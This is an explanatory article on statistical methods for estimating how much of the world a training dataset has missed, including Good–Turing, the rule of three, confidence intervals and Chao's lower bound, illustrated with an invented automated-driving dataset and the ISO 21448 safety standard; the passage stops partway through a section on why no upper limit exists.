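# Estimating how much of the world a training dataset has missed

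## What does it mean to ask how much of the world a dataset has missed?

A dataset recorded from the world is a sample, so it leaves out some of the world's variety. Statisticians have methods for estimating, from the sample alone, how probable the missing kinds of observation are and how many of them exist. Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey failed to find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) also lists uses in measuring vocabularies, the variety of passwords and the diversity of bacteria. Geneticists need the methods to work out how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

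Engineers who train and test automated vehicles on recorded driving face the same problem. An engineer may have sorted the recordings by kind of situation and not found a new kind for a while. Before the vehicle goes into service, the engineer needs to estimate how likely it is to encounter a kind of situation that the recordings do not contain.

The question is much older than automated driving. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya with a table listing 118 species he had caught once, 74 he had caught twice, and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring, and Fisher estimated 75. Fisher, Corbet and Williams published the analysis in *The relation between the number of species and the number of individuals* (1943). At about the same time, Alan Turing was working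 to break the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He found a formula for the probability of what a sample has not yet shown. The mathematician I. J. Good, who by his own account was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, published the formula in 1953. Turing also had a simple argument for it, but Good forgot the details, and *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) describes the argument as lost.

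### Segments, condition types and partitions

In an invented example, the engineer has a dataset of 10,000 ten-second driving segments, nearly 28 hours in total. The engineer assigns each segment to one condition type, such as "cut-in at night in rain" (in a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead). The types form a partition, meaning that every possible situation belongs to exactly one type, including situations nobody has recorded. A condition type corresponds to a species in ecology. The dataset contains 60 types.

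| Times recorded | Number of condition types | Segments they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (f1) | 12 |
| 2 | 5 (f2) | 10 |
| 3 | 4 (f3) | 12 |
| 4 | 2 (f4) | 8 |
| more than 20 | 37 | 9,958 |
| Total | 60 | 10,000 |

The numbers f1, f2 and so on are the frequency counts, and a type recorded exactly once is a singleton. The 37 common types make up almost the whole dataset. The other 23 account for 42 segments in total, less than half a percent of the driving.

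The number 60 depends on which features an engineer uses to sort situations into types. One who ignored the weather would count fewer types, and one who also noted the road surface would count more, so a situation is "new" only relative to some partition.

Whether a situation is new also depends on the dataset. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, distinguish the target distribution, which covers all driving situations, from the observed distribution of the training data. They define a corner case as an observation whose probability under the observed distribution is close to zero. Fog is therefore a corner case for a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather, but stops being one once the training set includes foggy images. Their definition replaces experts' handmade lists of difficult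 situations, which can be wrong. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive the car while the user stands ready to take over, operate only in traffic jams.

### Why safety engineers want the number

In the car industry, the demand for such a number has a formal source in ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). The term means the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle in which nothing has broken, but whose specification or performance is inadequate for some situation. One example in the standard is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that sets off the mistake is called a triggering condition. Engineers will anticipate some triggering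 conditions but not others.

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous, which makes four areas. Area 2 contains the known hazardous scenarios, which developers can examine one at a time, redesigning the system where the risk is too high. They can't do this for area 3, which contains the unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard instead requires developers to reduce the probability of area 3 to an acceptable level and show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria. In the sequence of work that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes, this comes under Clause 11, a search for unknown unsafe scenarios that complements the tests of known ones under Clause 10.

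The standard largely leaves developers to decide how to quantify area 3. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) found sixteen suggested methods in the standard for evaluating residual risk, but no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. A second edition of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an early stage, and the study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026.

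### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much has the dataset missed?" can mean at least three things. Here, pⱼ is the probability that a randomly drawn segment belongs to condition type j, and Nⱼ is the number of recorded segments of that type. A type is unseen if Nⱼ = 0 and pⱼ > 0.

The missing mass is the sum of pⱼ over all the unseen types. It is the probability that one more segment, drawn in the same way, will be of a type that the dataset lacks. The missing mass depends on the particular dataset as well as on the world. If two engineers each drew 10,000 segments from the same roads, their datasets would miss different types and so have different missing masses.

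Each unseen type adds one to the number of unseen types, whatever its probability. That number plus the 60 recorded types is the richness, the total number of types that exist.

The largest pⱼ among the unseen types is the probability of the most likely one. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) illustrates why someone might want this rather than the sum. In 2006 the New Zealand Ministry of Health recorded 58 new cancers among Māori females under 30. Its study distinguished 75 types of cancer, of which the 58 cases covered 37. The other 38 types are clearly possible in that population, and a health service would like to know how probable each of them could be.

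These quantities can change in opposite directions. Suppose that 10,000 types remain unseen and each has a probability of one in a million. A car would have to drive for about 2,800 hours, on average, to meet any given one of them. Together they add up to a missing mass of 1%, so the car meets some unseen type about every 17 minutes. Now suppose instead that only one type remains unseen, with a probability of 0.03%. The missing mass and the number of unseen types are both much smaller, but the most likely unseen type is 300 times more probable. The first case is worse if an engineer is concerned with how often the vehicle meets something unfamiliar, and the second is worse if the concern is one particular gap in the training data.

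The number of unseen types is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If we added a million types to either world, each with a probability of one in a trillion, the count would rise by a million but the missing mass would rise by only one millionth. No dataset of realistic size would reveal the difference. This is why, as Orlitsky and colleagues explain, statisticians who estimate the total number of types have to assume a minimum probability for each type. Orlitsky and colleagues also show that the count and the missing mass are both special cases of the number of new types that a further m observations would reveal. With m = 1 the expected number is the missing mass, and with m infinite it is the number of unseen types.

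Readers of ISO 21448 can make the same mistake. The standard draws its four areas as regions of a diagram, and Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of a region represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do. The missing mass also differs from the probability of area 3, because many unseen types will be harmless, and a type with hundreds of recordings can include a dangerous variant that the partition does not separate out, such as a cut-in by a trailer that the camera cannot tell from the sky.

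### Independent sampling and two kinds of error

To infer anything about the next segment from 10,000 recorded ones, the engineer has to assume something about how segments arise. The usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every segment comes from the same distribution and none affects the chances of any other. Drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back before the next draw satisfies this exactly. Picking ten-second windows at random from a year of driving by a large fleet would come reasonably close. Recording one car for twenty-eight hours straight would not, since a segment in heavy rain usually follows another segment in heavy rain. Fisher and colleagues warned that even their butterfly data were less strictly randomized for the more common species. For the next segment to be identically distributed, the vehicle in service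 must meet each type of situation with the same probability as the recording car did.

An estimate of the missing mass will be somewhat wrong even when the assumption holds, and we can measure the error in two ways. The additive error is the difference between the estimate and the truth, and the relative error is that difference as a fraction of the truth. If the true missing mass is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.2%, the additive error is 0.1 percentage points and the relative error is 100%. If the true missing mass is 10% and the estimate is 10.1%, the additive error is the same, but the relative error is only 1%.

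When a dataset has missed little, a small additive error is easy to achieve. If the true missing mass is 0.1%, always answering "zero" is off by only 0.1 percentage points. But a fleet that drives a million segments a day meets unseen types 1,000 times a day if the missing mass is 0.1% and 2,000 times if it is 0.2%, while an estimate of zero implies that it never meets them. When exposure multiplies the estimate like this, relative error is what matters.

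### The rule of three

There is one bound on the unseen that needs no knowledge of the other types at all. Fix on a single condition type before looking at the data, say a horse on the motorway, and let p be its probability. A random segment fails to show a horse with probability 1 − p. If the segments are independent, all n of them fail to show one with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which such a complete absence would happen only one time in twenty:

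(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that if the true probability were higher than 3/n, fewer than one dataset in twenty would contain no horse.

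For the 10,000 segments the limit is 0.0003, or one horse in about nine hours of driving. Drug regulators routinely use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the risk could still be one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975.

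The rule covers one type, chosen in advance. An engineer who wants a limit that holds for all k absent types on a list at once can replace 0.05 with 0.05/k in the derivation. For 100 types, the limit rises from 0.0003 to about 0.00076, and it keeps rising as the list grows. This method also needs a list, so it can't cover types that nobody has thought of. Painsky derived a limit that needs no list and does not grow with the number of types. For 10,000 independent segments, his formula gives a limit of about 0.001, so we can be 95% confident that no unseen type has a probability above 0.001. There may be many unseen types, so this limit tells us very little about their total probability.

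The rule of three can also bound the sum if the engineer treats "any new type" as the single event. Suppose the engineer decides beforehand to catalogue the types in the first 9,000 segments and test on the last 1,000, and the last 1,000 contain no new types. Then, with 95% confidence, all the types outside the catalogue have a total probability below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Although the test covers nearly three hours of recordings, this bound still allows an uncatalogued type to appear once an hour. The engineer has to choose the split in advance. If the engineer instead counts back from the end of the recordings to the most recent discovery, that stretch was selected because it contained nothing new, and the 95% no longer holds.

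This bound also uses the first 9,000 segments only to decide which types count as known, and ignores how often each type appeared in them. The Good–Turing formula uses these frequencies, particularly the number of singletons. If the world had 10,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in a million, we would expect about a hundred singletons from them among 10,000 segments, but the engineer's dataset has only twelve.

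## How can conditions seen once reveal the probability of those never seen?

The simplest way to turn the engineer's counts into probabilities is to divide each one by 10,000. A type with 500 recordings then gets a probability of 5%, a singleton gets 0.01%, and an unseen type gets zero. The frequencies of the 60 recorded types add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the missing mass.

If a dataset is missing any types, the observed frequencies overestimate the combined probability of the types it contains, and the overestimate is proportionally largest for the rare ones. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the formula for this excess. Suppose a type has a probability of exactly one in 10,000. It appears once on average in a dataset of 10,000 segments, but about 37% of such datasets do not contain it, and the rest contain it 1.58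 times on average. An engineer who calculates frequencies only for recorded types will therefore overestimate this type's probability by more than half, on average, when it is recorded.

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a remedy in the eighteenth century, when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every morning so far. As Painsky describes it, Laplace added one to the count of every possible type, including the unseen ones, before dividing. With n observations and k possible types, each unseen type gets a probability of 1/(n + k). To use this rule, the engineer has to know k. Suppose 10,000 recordings contain 60 types. If 100 types exist, the rule gives the 40 unseen ones a combined probability of 40/10,100, or 0.4%. For the same recordings, if 1,000 types exist, it gives the 940 unseen ones 940/11,000, or 8.5%. Painsky adds that rules of this kind perform poorly when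 the number of types is large compared with the sample.

### Holding out one segment at a time

Turing's wartime problem shows why even a known k may not help. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount that German naval operators picked a three-letter sequence for each Enigma key from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. People opening a book tend to land on the same places, such as the top of a page where the binding has creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the operators had already used the current sequence, which he could not see. He could count the possible sequences, but he did not know how unevenly the operators chose among them.

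His estimate of the missing mass, now known as the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of singletons divided by the number of observations, f1/n. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short argument for it using leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard way to test a prediction on data not used to make it.

The missing mass is the probability that the next segment will be of a new type. The engineer can estimate it by treating each recorded segment as if it were the next. She takes one segment out of the dataset, checks whether its type occurs among the other 9,999, puts it back, and repeats this for every segment. A held-out segment is new only if its type was recorded once, because any other type still has a recording in the dataset. There are 12 of these singletons, so the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At that rate, a car would meet an unseen type about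 once every 2.3 hours.

The same procedure estimates the total probability of the 12 types that the engineer has seen exactly once. A held-out segment has one other recording of its type in the data if that type has two recordings in all. Five types have two recordings each, which makes ten such segments, so the estimate is about 10/10,000, or 0.10%. The raw frequency of the 12 types is slightly higher, at 0.12%, as expected from the excess described above. In general, Turing's formula estimates the total probability of the types seen k times as (k + 1) times the number of types seen k + 1 times, divided by n.

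### What the estimate gets right on average

The probabilities behind the hold-out argument are easy to write down. A type with probability p appears exactly once among n independent segments if one segment shows it and the other n − 1 do not. Any of the n segments could be the one, so the probability of this is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all types gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

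E[f1/n] = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

where E stands for the average over all possible datasets. The factor (1 − p)^(n−1) is the probability that n − 1 segments fail to show the type. Each term is therefore a type's probability multiplied by its chance of being absent, and the sum is the expected missing mass of a dataset with n − 1 segments. The estimate is exactly right, on average, for a dataset one segment smaller than the engineer's.

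For the full dataset, the estimate is slightly too high, because one more segment can only reduce the missing mass. McAllester and Schapire proved that this bias is at most 1/n. It equals the expected total probability of the types seen once, divided by n. The engineer has just estimated that probability as 0.10%, so the bias is about one ten-millionth, 12,000 times smaller than the missing-mass estimate. Each further segment is expected to reduce the missing mass by the same amount. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of generative models, estimates this reduction as 2f2/n², the same expression used here for the bias.

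An estimate can be right on average across datasets and still be wrong for a particular one. Suppose that all types are common except one, which has a probability of 0.03%. About 5% of datasets with 10,000 segments will not contain it. Their missing mass is 0.03%, but they have no singletons, so the estimate is zero. Another 15% or so will contain it exactly once. Their missing mass is zero, but the estimate is 0.01%. The underestimate is three times as large as the overestimate and about a third as frequent, so the two almost cancel when averaged over many datasets, but this doesn't correct the estimate for the one dataset an engineer has.

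With many rare types, the errors balance out within a single dataset. In the earlier example of 10,000 types, each with a probability of one in a million, the expected estimate is 0.99%, and the actual missing mass would be very close to that. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* simulated two worlds, one with equally likely types and one where the probabilities fell off geometrically. Over 100 repetitions of each experiment, the estimate closely followed the true missing mass and varied less as the data grew.

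The method also works for part of the world. An engineer worried about night driving can divide the number of night-time singletons by all 10,000 segments. If five of the twelve singletons are night-time types, unseen night-time types have an estimated combined probability of 0.05%. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the unseen probability in any such part can be estimated at the same rate, 1/n, as the whole missing mass, if the part is fixed in advance.

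### An approximate interval for the engineer's 0.12%

How far off might the 0.12% be? Let λ = np be the number of times that a type appears on average. For a rare type, the probability of appearing exactly once is about λe^(−λ), and in that case the type adds 1/n to the estimate although it is not missing. The probability of not appearing is about e^(−λ), and then the estimate lacks the λ/n that the type contributes to the missing mass. Squaring the two errors and weighting them by their probabilities gives

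(λe^(−λ) + λ²e^(−λ)) / n²

The first term in the brackets is the probability of seeing the type once, and the second is twice the probability of seeing it twice. Summed over all types, the brackets come to about f1 + 2f2. A small correction accounts for the fact that the counts have to add up to n, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(f1 + 2f2 − f1²/n) / n

The statistician Warren Esty published an interval based on this formula in 1983. For the engineer's data, the formula gives a standard error of √(12 + 10 − 0.0144)/10,000, or 0.047 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors, so the interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.21%. At the lower end the car meets an unseen type every ten hours, and at the upper end every 80 minutes. The interval is wide for a dataset of 10,000 segments, but only the 17 types seen once or twice,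 out of 60, contribute to the calculation.

The normal approximation works best when many types are on the edge of being seen. When only a few are, a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, fits better. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* compared the two approaches in simulations. It drew 5,000 samples for each combination of distribution and sample size and recorded how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. Its normal interval omits the small correction in Esty's formula, so it is slightly wider, and it contained the true value more often than Esty's, sometimes by a significant margin. With only 12 singletons, the correction makes no practical difference.

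Neither interval was best in every case. When all types were equally likely, the normal interval did very well and the Poisson interval was usually worse. When each type was 90% as probable as the one before, the normal interval again came close to 95%. The Poisson interval did better when each type was only a tenth as probable as the one before, which leaves very few types that a sample could easily either include or miss. The paper therefore recommends using the Poisson interval when f1 + 2f2 is below 4 and the normal interval otherwise. This rule performed well in nearly every case, although the cut-off was chosen by trial and the paper leaves the best value open. The engineer's f1 + 2f2 is 22, so the normal interval applies. The Poisson interval would run from 0.06% to 0.21%.

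### When there are no singletons

The choice of interval matters most when a dataset has no singletons and the estimate is zero. If no types were seen twice either, the standard error is also zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point. Taken literally, that would mean 95% confidence that nothing is missing. With five types seen twice and still no singletons, the normal interval runs from zero to 0.06%.

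The Poisson interval always has some width. Even with no singletons, it runs from zero to 3.69/n, or 0.037% for 10,000 segments. This upper limit is close to the one from the rule of three because both divide the negative log of an error rate by n. The rule of three uses −ln 0.05, which is about 3, while the Poisson interval allows 2.5% for error on each side and so uses −ln 0.025, which is about 3.69.

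*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* also compares the normal and Poisson intervals in a simulation of the total probability of types seen exactly three times, using samples of ten million observations from a very large number of equally likely types. The estimate was zero in all 100 samples. The normal interval, which was just the point zero, contained the true probability in 82 samples, and the Poisson interval contained it in all 100. An engineer whose dataset has no singletons left should therefore report the Poisson limit rather than zero.

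### Limits that hold for every distribution

An engineer may not want to rely on an approximation whose quality depends on the unknown distribution, and can instead ask how large the error could be in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) showed that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate, for the least favourable distribution, lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n when the sample size n is large. *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (Acharya, Bao and colleagues) then identified the lower figure as the exact one but left out the full proof, which *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) supplied.

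For 10,000 segments, 0.608/n corresponds to a typical error of 0.78 percentage points, more than six times the engineer's whole estimate. But this worst case occurs when there are about 11,700 equally likely types, which is very different from the engineer's dataset. A sample of 10,000 would then miss 43% of the world by probability, so an error of 0.78 points would hardly matter. Skorski also calculated how the worst case improves when the number of types has a known maximum. By his formula, if the engineer could be sure that no more than 100 types exist, the typical error in the worst case would fall to about 0.09 points, which is still three-quarters of the estimate. Whether the relative error can be controlled at all is a separate question that depends on the tail of the distribution.

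McAllester and Schapire had earlier looked for something stronger than a typical error, namely a limit that holds with a stated confidence for every distribution and every sample size. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f1/n + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/n)

The constant 2√2 + √3 is about 4.56. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and with 10,000 segments the second term is 9.2 percentage points. The engineer could then say only that the missing mass is below 9.3%. The paper's two-sided bound has a margin of 79 points, which is too wide to be useful at this sample size.

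The 9.2-point margin is a hundred times that of the normal interval. The proof bounds how much the missing mass and the estimate could change if a single segment were replaced with any other, then allows for a change of that size at all 10,000 positions. In the engineer's dataset, nearly every segment belongs to a type with more than 20 recordings, and exchanging one of these for another common one changes neither the estimate nor the missing mass. The normal interval reflects this because it depends on f1 and f2. McAllester and Schapire's margin depends only on n and δ, so it would be just as wide if all 10,000 segments were of different types. A normal interval for the worst possible distribution would have a margin of about 1.5 points. So roughly a factor of 17 comes from allowing for distributions unlike the engineer's, and the remaining factor of six comes from using loose inequalities.

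Later work has narrowed the gap. McAllester and Ortiz pointed out that the missing mass is a sum of terms of very different sizes, which the standard inequalities handle badly, and developed inequalities better suited to it. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues derived a limit that is tighter for small samples, to study how a classifier performs on cases that differ from all its training examples. A 2024 bound by Stefano Favaro and Zacharie Naulet, which *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* includes in its comparison, also uses the number of types in the sample. With 60 types in 10,000 segments, its 95% interval runs from zero to 2.9%. In the simulations, such intervals contained the true value almost every time, so they were much wider than necessary.

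The engineer can do better still with the hold-out test behind the 0.3% limit in the previous section. The engineer divides the segments at random into two halves, catalogues the types in the first, and counts the segments in the second whose type is not in the catalogue. Once the first half is fixed, every segment in the second half has the same chance of being new, so the count follows a binomial distribution however common or rare each type is. Based on the engineer's frequency counts, we would expect about ten of the 5,000 segments in the second half to be new. If there are exactly ten, the 95% upper limit on the missing mass of the first half is 0.34%. The full dataset contains the first half, so its missing mass cannot be higher. The engineer must use the first random split, though, rather than try several and report the best.

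| Method | 95% limits for the engineer's dataset | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 0.03% to 0.21% | large samples with many rare types, approximately |
| Poisson interval | 0.06% to 0.21% | large samples with few rare types, approximately |
| Random split, ten new segments in the second half | below 0.34% | any distribution |
| Favaro and Naulet | 0 to 2.9% | any distribution |
| McAllester and Schapire | below 9.3% | any distribution |

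An engineer can quote the normal interval as an approximation, but not as a guarantee. McAllester and Schapire's 9.3% is a valid guarantee but weaker than necessary, because the random split guarantees a limit only about three times the estimate. Every row of the table assumes independent segments, so consecutive recordings from a single car would undermine both the guarantees and the approximations.

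### Can another formula do better?

Good–Turing uses only the singletons to estimate the missing mass, and ignores f2, f3 and the rest. Lee and Böhme worked out exactly what the other counts add. They start from the expected missing mass of the full dataset, Σ p(1 − p)^n, and split off one factor of (1 − p):

Σ p(1 − p)^n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1) − Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1)

The first sum on the right is E[f1]/n. The second is almost E[f2] divided by the number of ways to choose two segments from n, but has one factor of (1 − p) too many. Splitting off that factor in the same way produces a term in f3, then one in f4, and so on:

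E[missing mass] = E[f1]/n − E[f2]/C(n,2) + E[f3]/C(n,3) − …

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. The last term is the probability that n + 1 segments in a row would all be of the same type. Even if one type made up half of all driving, this probability would be 0.5 to the power of 10,000. The expected missing mass therefore depends almost entirely on the expected frequency counts. Two worlds with the same expected counts have practically the same expected missing mass, even if one has a thousand types and the other a million.

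The engineer doesn't know the expected counts, but putting the actual counts into the series instead gives an estimate with almost no bias. The gain is tiny, since the term in f2 is 5 divided by about 50 million, which changes the estimate from 0.12% to 0.11999%. Lee and Böhme found that the variance of this direct estimator is too high for practical use. In a test with 100 equally likely types and 100 observations, it reduced the bias from 0.0037 to 10^(−200), but its mean squared error was 0.00235, the same as Good–Turing's. Variance already accounted for over 99% of Good–Turing's error, so removing the bias made no difference to the total.

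Lee and Böhme then looked for formulas with less variance. The step that splits off a factor of (1 − p) can be applied in many different orders, and can also be reversed to bring in counts from smaller parts of the sample. Each sequence gives a different expression for the same expected missing mass, and each expression suggests a different estimator. Lee and Böhme search among them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best. Ranking the candidates requires an estimate of how large their errors would be in the world that produced the sample, so the program builds a rough model of that world. The model takes the probabilities of the recorded types from Good–Turing and divides the estimated missing mass equally among an estimated number of unseen types, which means the search depends on the estimate it is supposed to improve.

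Lee and Böhme tested the search method on six kinds of distribution with 100 types each, repeating every experiment 100 times. The estimators it found had a mean squared error that was on average 76% of Good–Turing's with 50 observations, 79% with 100 and 87% with 200. When there were at least as many observations as types, the new estimator was better than Good–Turing in about 93% of runs. A search took just under a minute on average.

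These results are compatible with a proof by Acharya and colleagues that, in large samples, no estimator can have a worst-case squared error below 0.570/n, only about 6% less than Good–Turing's 0.608/n. That limit concerns the distribution on which an estimator does worst. The same estimator can do much better on others, and Lee and Böhme measured the error on six particular kinds of distribution. The formulas that the search finds also do not transfer well. When Lee and Böhme applied an estimator found on a very uneven distribution to equally likely types, its variance rose sharply.

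Reducing the squared error to 80% of its original value makes the typical error about 11% smaller. If the engineer's dataset benefited as much, the interval would narrow from 0.03–0.21% to about 0.04–0.20%. The benefit would probably be smaller, because the experiments used samples that had missed a large part of the distribution, and the improvement shrank as the samples grew. In a test on the speaking characters in Shakespeare's plays, the search reduced the squared error by 29% with 100 observations but by only 2% with 500.

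## How many conditions are still unseen, and how many would more collection find?

The engineer's estimated missing mass of 0.12% is almost certainly spread over more than one condition type. A car would meet a single type with that probability every 2.3 hours. The type would appear about 12 times in 10,000 segments, and only one dataset in 160,000 would lack it. The mass could instead be spread over something close to 1,200 types that each have a probability of one in a million. The recordings give a lower limit on the number of unseen types, but no upper limit.

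### A lower limit from the types seen once and twice

The statistician Anne Chao published the best-known lower limit in 1984. Writing f0 for the number of unseen types, it is

f0 ≥ f1²/(2f2)

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews the proof, which works for both single observations and larger units such as whole drives. As before, the expected number of singletons, E[f1], is the sum of np(1 − p)^(n−1) over all types. By the same reasoning, E[f0] is the sum of (1 − p)^n and E[f2] is the sum of C(n,2)p²(1 − p)^(n−2).

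By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any two lists of numbers a and b satisfy (Σab)² ≤ Σa² × Σb². Taking a = (1 − p)^(n/2) and b = p(1 − p)^(n/2−1) for each type gives

[Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)]² ≤ Σ (1 − p)^n × Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−2)

The left side is (E[f1]/n)², and the two sums on the right are E[f0] and E[f2]/C(n,2). Rearranging,

E[f0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E[f1]²/(2E[f2])

The factor (n − 1)/n is practically 1 for 10,000 segments. The engineer's counts give 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 unseen types, so at least 74.4 types exist in all.

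Chao and Colwell also derive this number from the Good–Turing formula. The 12 singletons have an estimated total probability of 0.10%, or about 0.0083% each. Types the engineer has never seen should be no more probable, on average, than those seen once. If the missing mass of 0.12% consists of types averaging at most 0.0083%, there must be at least 14.4 of them. A car would meet a particular type with a probability of 0.0083% about once in 33 hours.

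The two sides of the inequality are exactly equal only if every type has the same probability, but they are nearly equal if the rare types are about equally probable, because common types contribute almost nothing to any of the three sums. Otherwise, the true number is higher than the formula gives, and f1 and f2 alone are not enough to calculate by how much. *Saved in translation?*, a 2026 paper that applies the formula to lost medieval literature, justifies using it by arguing that a reliable lower bound is worth more than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

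The proof of the bound concerns expected counts, but the engineer has only the actual ones, which are subject to chance. One more recording of a singleton would change f1 and f2 to 11 and 6 and lower the bound from 14.4 to 10.1. Chao's variance formula gives a standard error of 11.2 types for the engineer's data and a 95% interval of about 4 to 55 unseen types. The interval covers only the random error in f1 and f2, so its upper end is not an upper limit on the number of unseen types unless the rare types are equally probable.

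Labelling mistakes matter for the same reason. If three of the twelve singletons were actually misclassified examples of common situations, the bound would fall to 8.1. Biologists who identify microbes by their DNA face a severe version of this problem because reading errors produce sequences that appear once and do not exist in nature. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, note that analysts often delete all singletons for this reason. Deleting them would make Chao's formula return zero unseen types. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* instead applies the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to higher counts, estimating the true number of singletons from the types seen more than once.

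A later version of the bound adds a correction calculated from f3 and f4. For the engineer's data, the correction is 3.5 types, which raises the bound to 17.9. In *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to a software package for these calculations, Colling suggests treating the original bound as weak when the correction exceeds about 10% of the recorded types. For the engineer's data, it is 6%.

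### Estimates that assume more

Other methods aim at the total itself, and each needs an assumption about the types that nobody has seen.

The jackknife assumes that the number of unseen types is a/n, where n is the number of segments and a is a constant. Removing one segment would then raise the number unseen by a/(n(n − 1)). In the actual dataset, removing a segment loses a type only if the segment is a singleton, so the average loss is f1/n. Setting the two equal gives a = (n − 1)f1, so the number of unseen types, a/n, is approximately f1, or 12. A second-order version, which adds a term in 1/n², gives 2f1 − f2, or 19.

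The first-order jackknife estimate of unseen types can never exceed the number of singletons. In the earlier world of 10,000 types with a probability of one in a million each, a typical dataset would contain about 99 singletons and miss about 9,900 types, but the jackknife estimate would be 99. Chao's formula is exactly right for that world with the expected counts, but the expected f2 is 0.5, and the actual f2 must be a whole number. If it is zero or one, the formula gives about 4,900.

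The abundance-based coverage estimator, or ACE, sets the common types aside and estimates what share of the rare driving the recorded rare types cover. Types with more than ten recordings usually count as common. The engineer has 23 rarer types, which account for 42 segments, 12 of them singletons. The Good–Turing formula puts their coverage of the rare driving at 1 − 12/42, or 71%. If all rare types were equally probable, the 23 would also be 71% of the number of rare types, making 32.2 in total and 9.2 unseen. ACE then corrects for how unevenly the recordings are spread over the rare types, which raises the estimate of unseen types to 10.6. Schmitz and Rahmann warn that ACE is sensitive to the cut-off between rare and common, but any cut-off from 4 to 20 gives the same answer here because no type has between 5 and 20 recordings.

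Capture–recapture comes from the study of animal populations. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population. The engineer can do the same with types by splitting the dataset randomly in half. On average, each half would contain about 52 types, and 44 would appear in both. The estimated total is then 52 × 52/44, or about 61, which leaves only one unseen type.

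This answer is far too low because the method assumes that every type has the same chance of appearing in a given half. The 37 common types are practically certain to appear in both, which inflates the overlap. Without them, each half contains about 15 types with 7 in common, which gives 32 rare types, nine of them unseen. Even this is probably too low, since the more probable rare types still tend to appear in both halves. The method also assumes that the two samples are independent, but two cars that follow the same commuter route would share too many types.

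| Method | Estimated unseen types | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chao's bound | at least 14.4 | independent segments |
| Chao's bound with f3 and f4 | at least 17.9 | independent segments |
| Jackknife, first order | 12 | unseen types decline as 1/n |
| Jackknife, second order | 19 | as above, with a 1/n² term |
| ACE | 10.6 | rare types differ only moderately in probability |
| Capture–recapture, all types | 1 | all types equally likely to appear |
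| Capture–recapture, rare types | 9 | rare types equally likely to appear |

Several of these estimates are below Chao's lower bound. Random error in so few counts could explain the smaller gaps, but the data don't justify reporting the ACE figure as the number of types left to find. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple estimators based on singletons usually underestimate the total when the types differ widely in probability and the sample is small.

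### Why the data cannot give an upper limit

Suppose two cars each record for a week, and the engineer notes which types appear in each car's recordings. If there are 100 types, and each has a 50% chance of appearing in a given car's week, then on average 25 types appear in both cars' recordings, 50 in exactly one car's, and 25 in neither. If there are instead 125 types, of which 25 have an 80% chance and 100 have a 30% chance, then on average 25 types still appear in both and 50 in exactly one, but 50 appear in neither.

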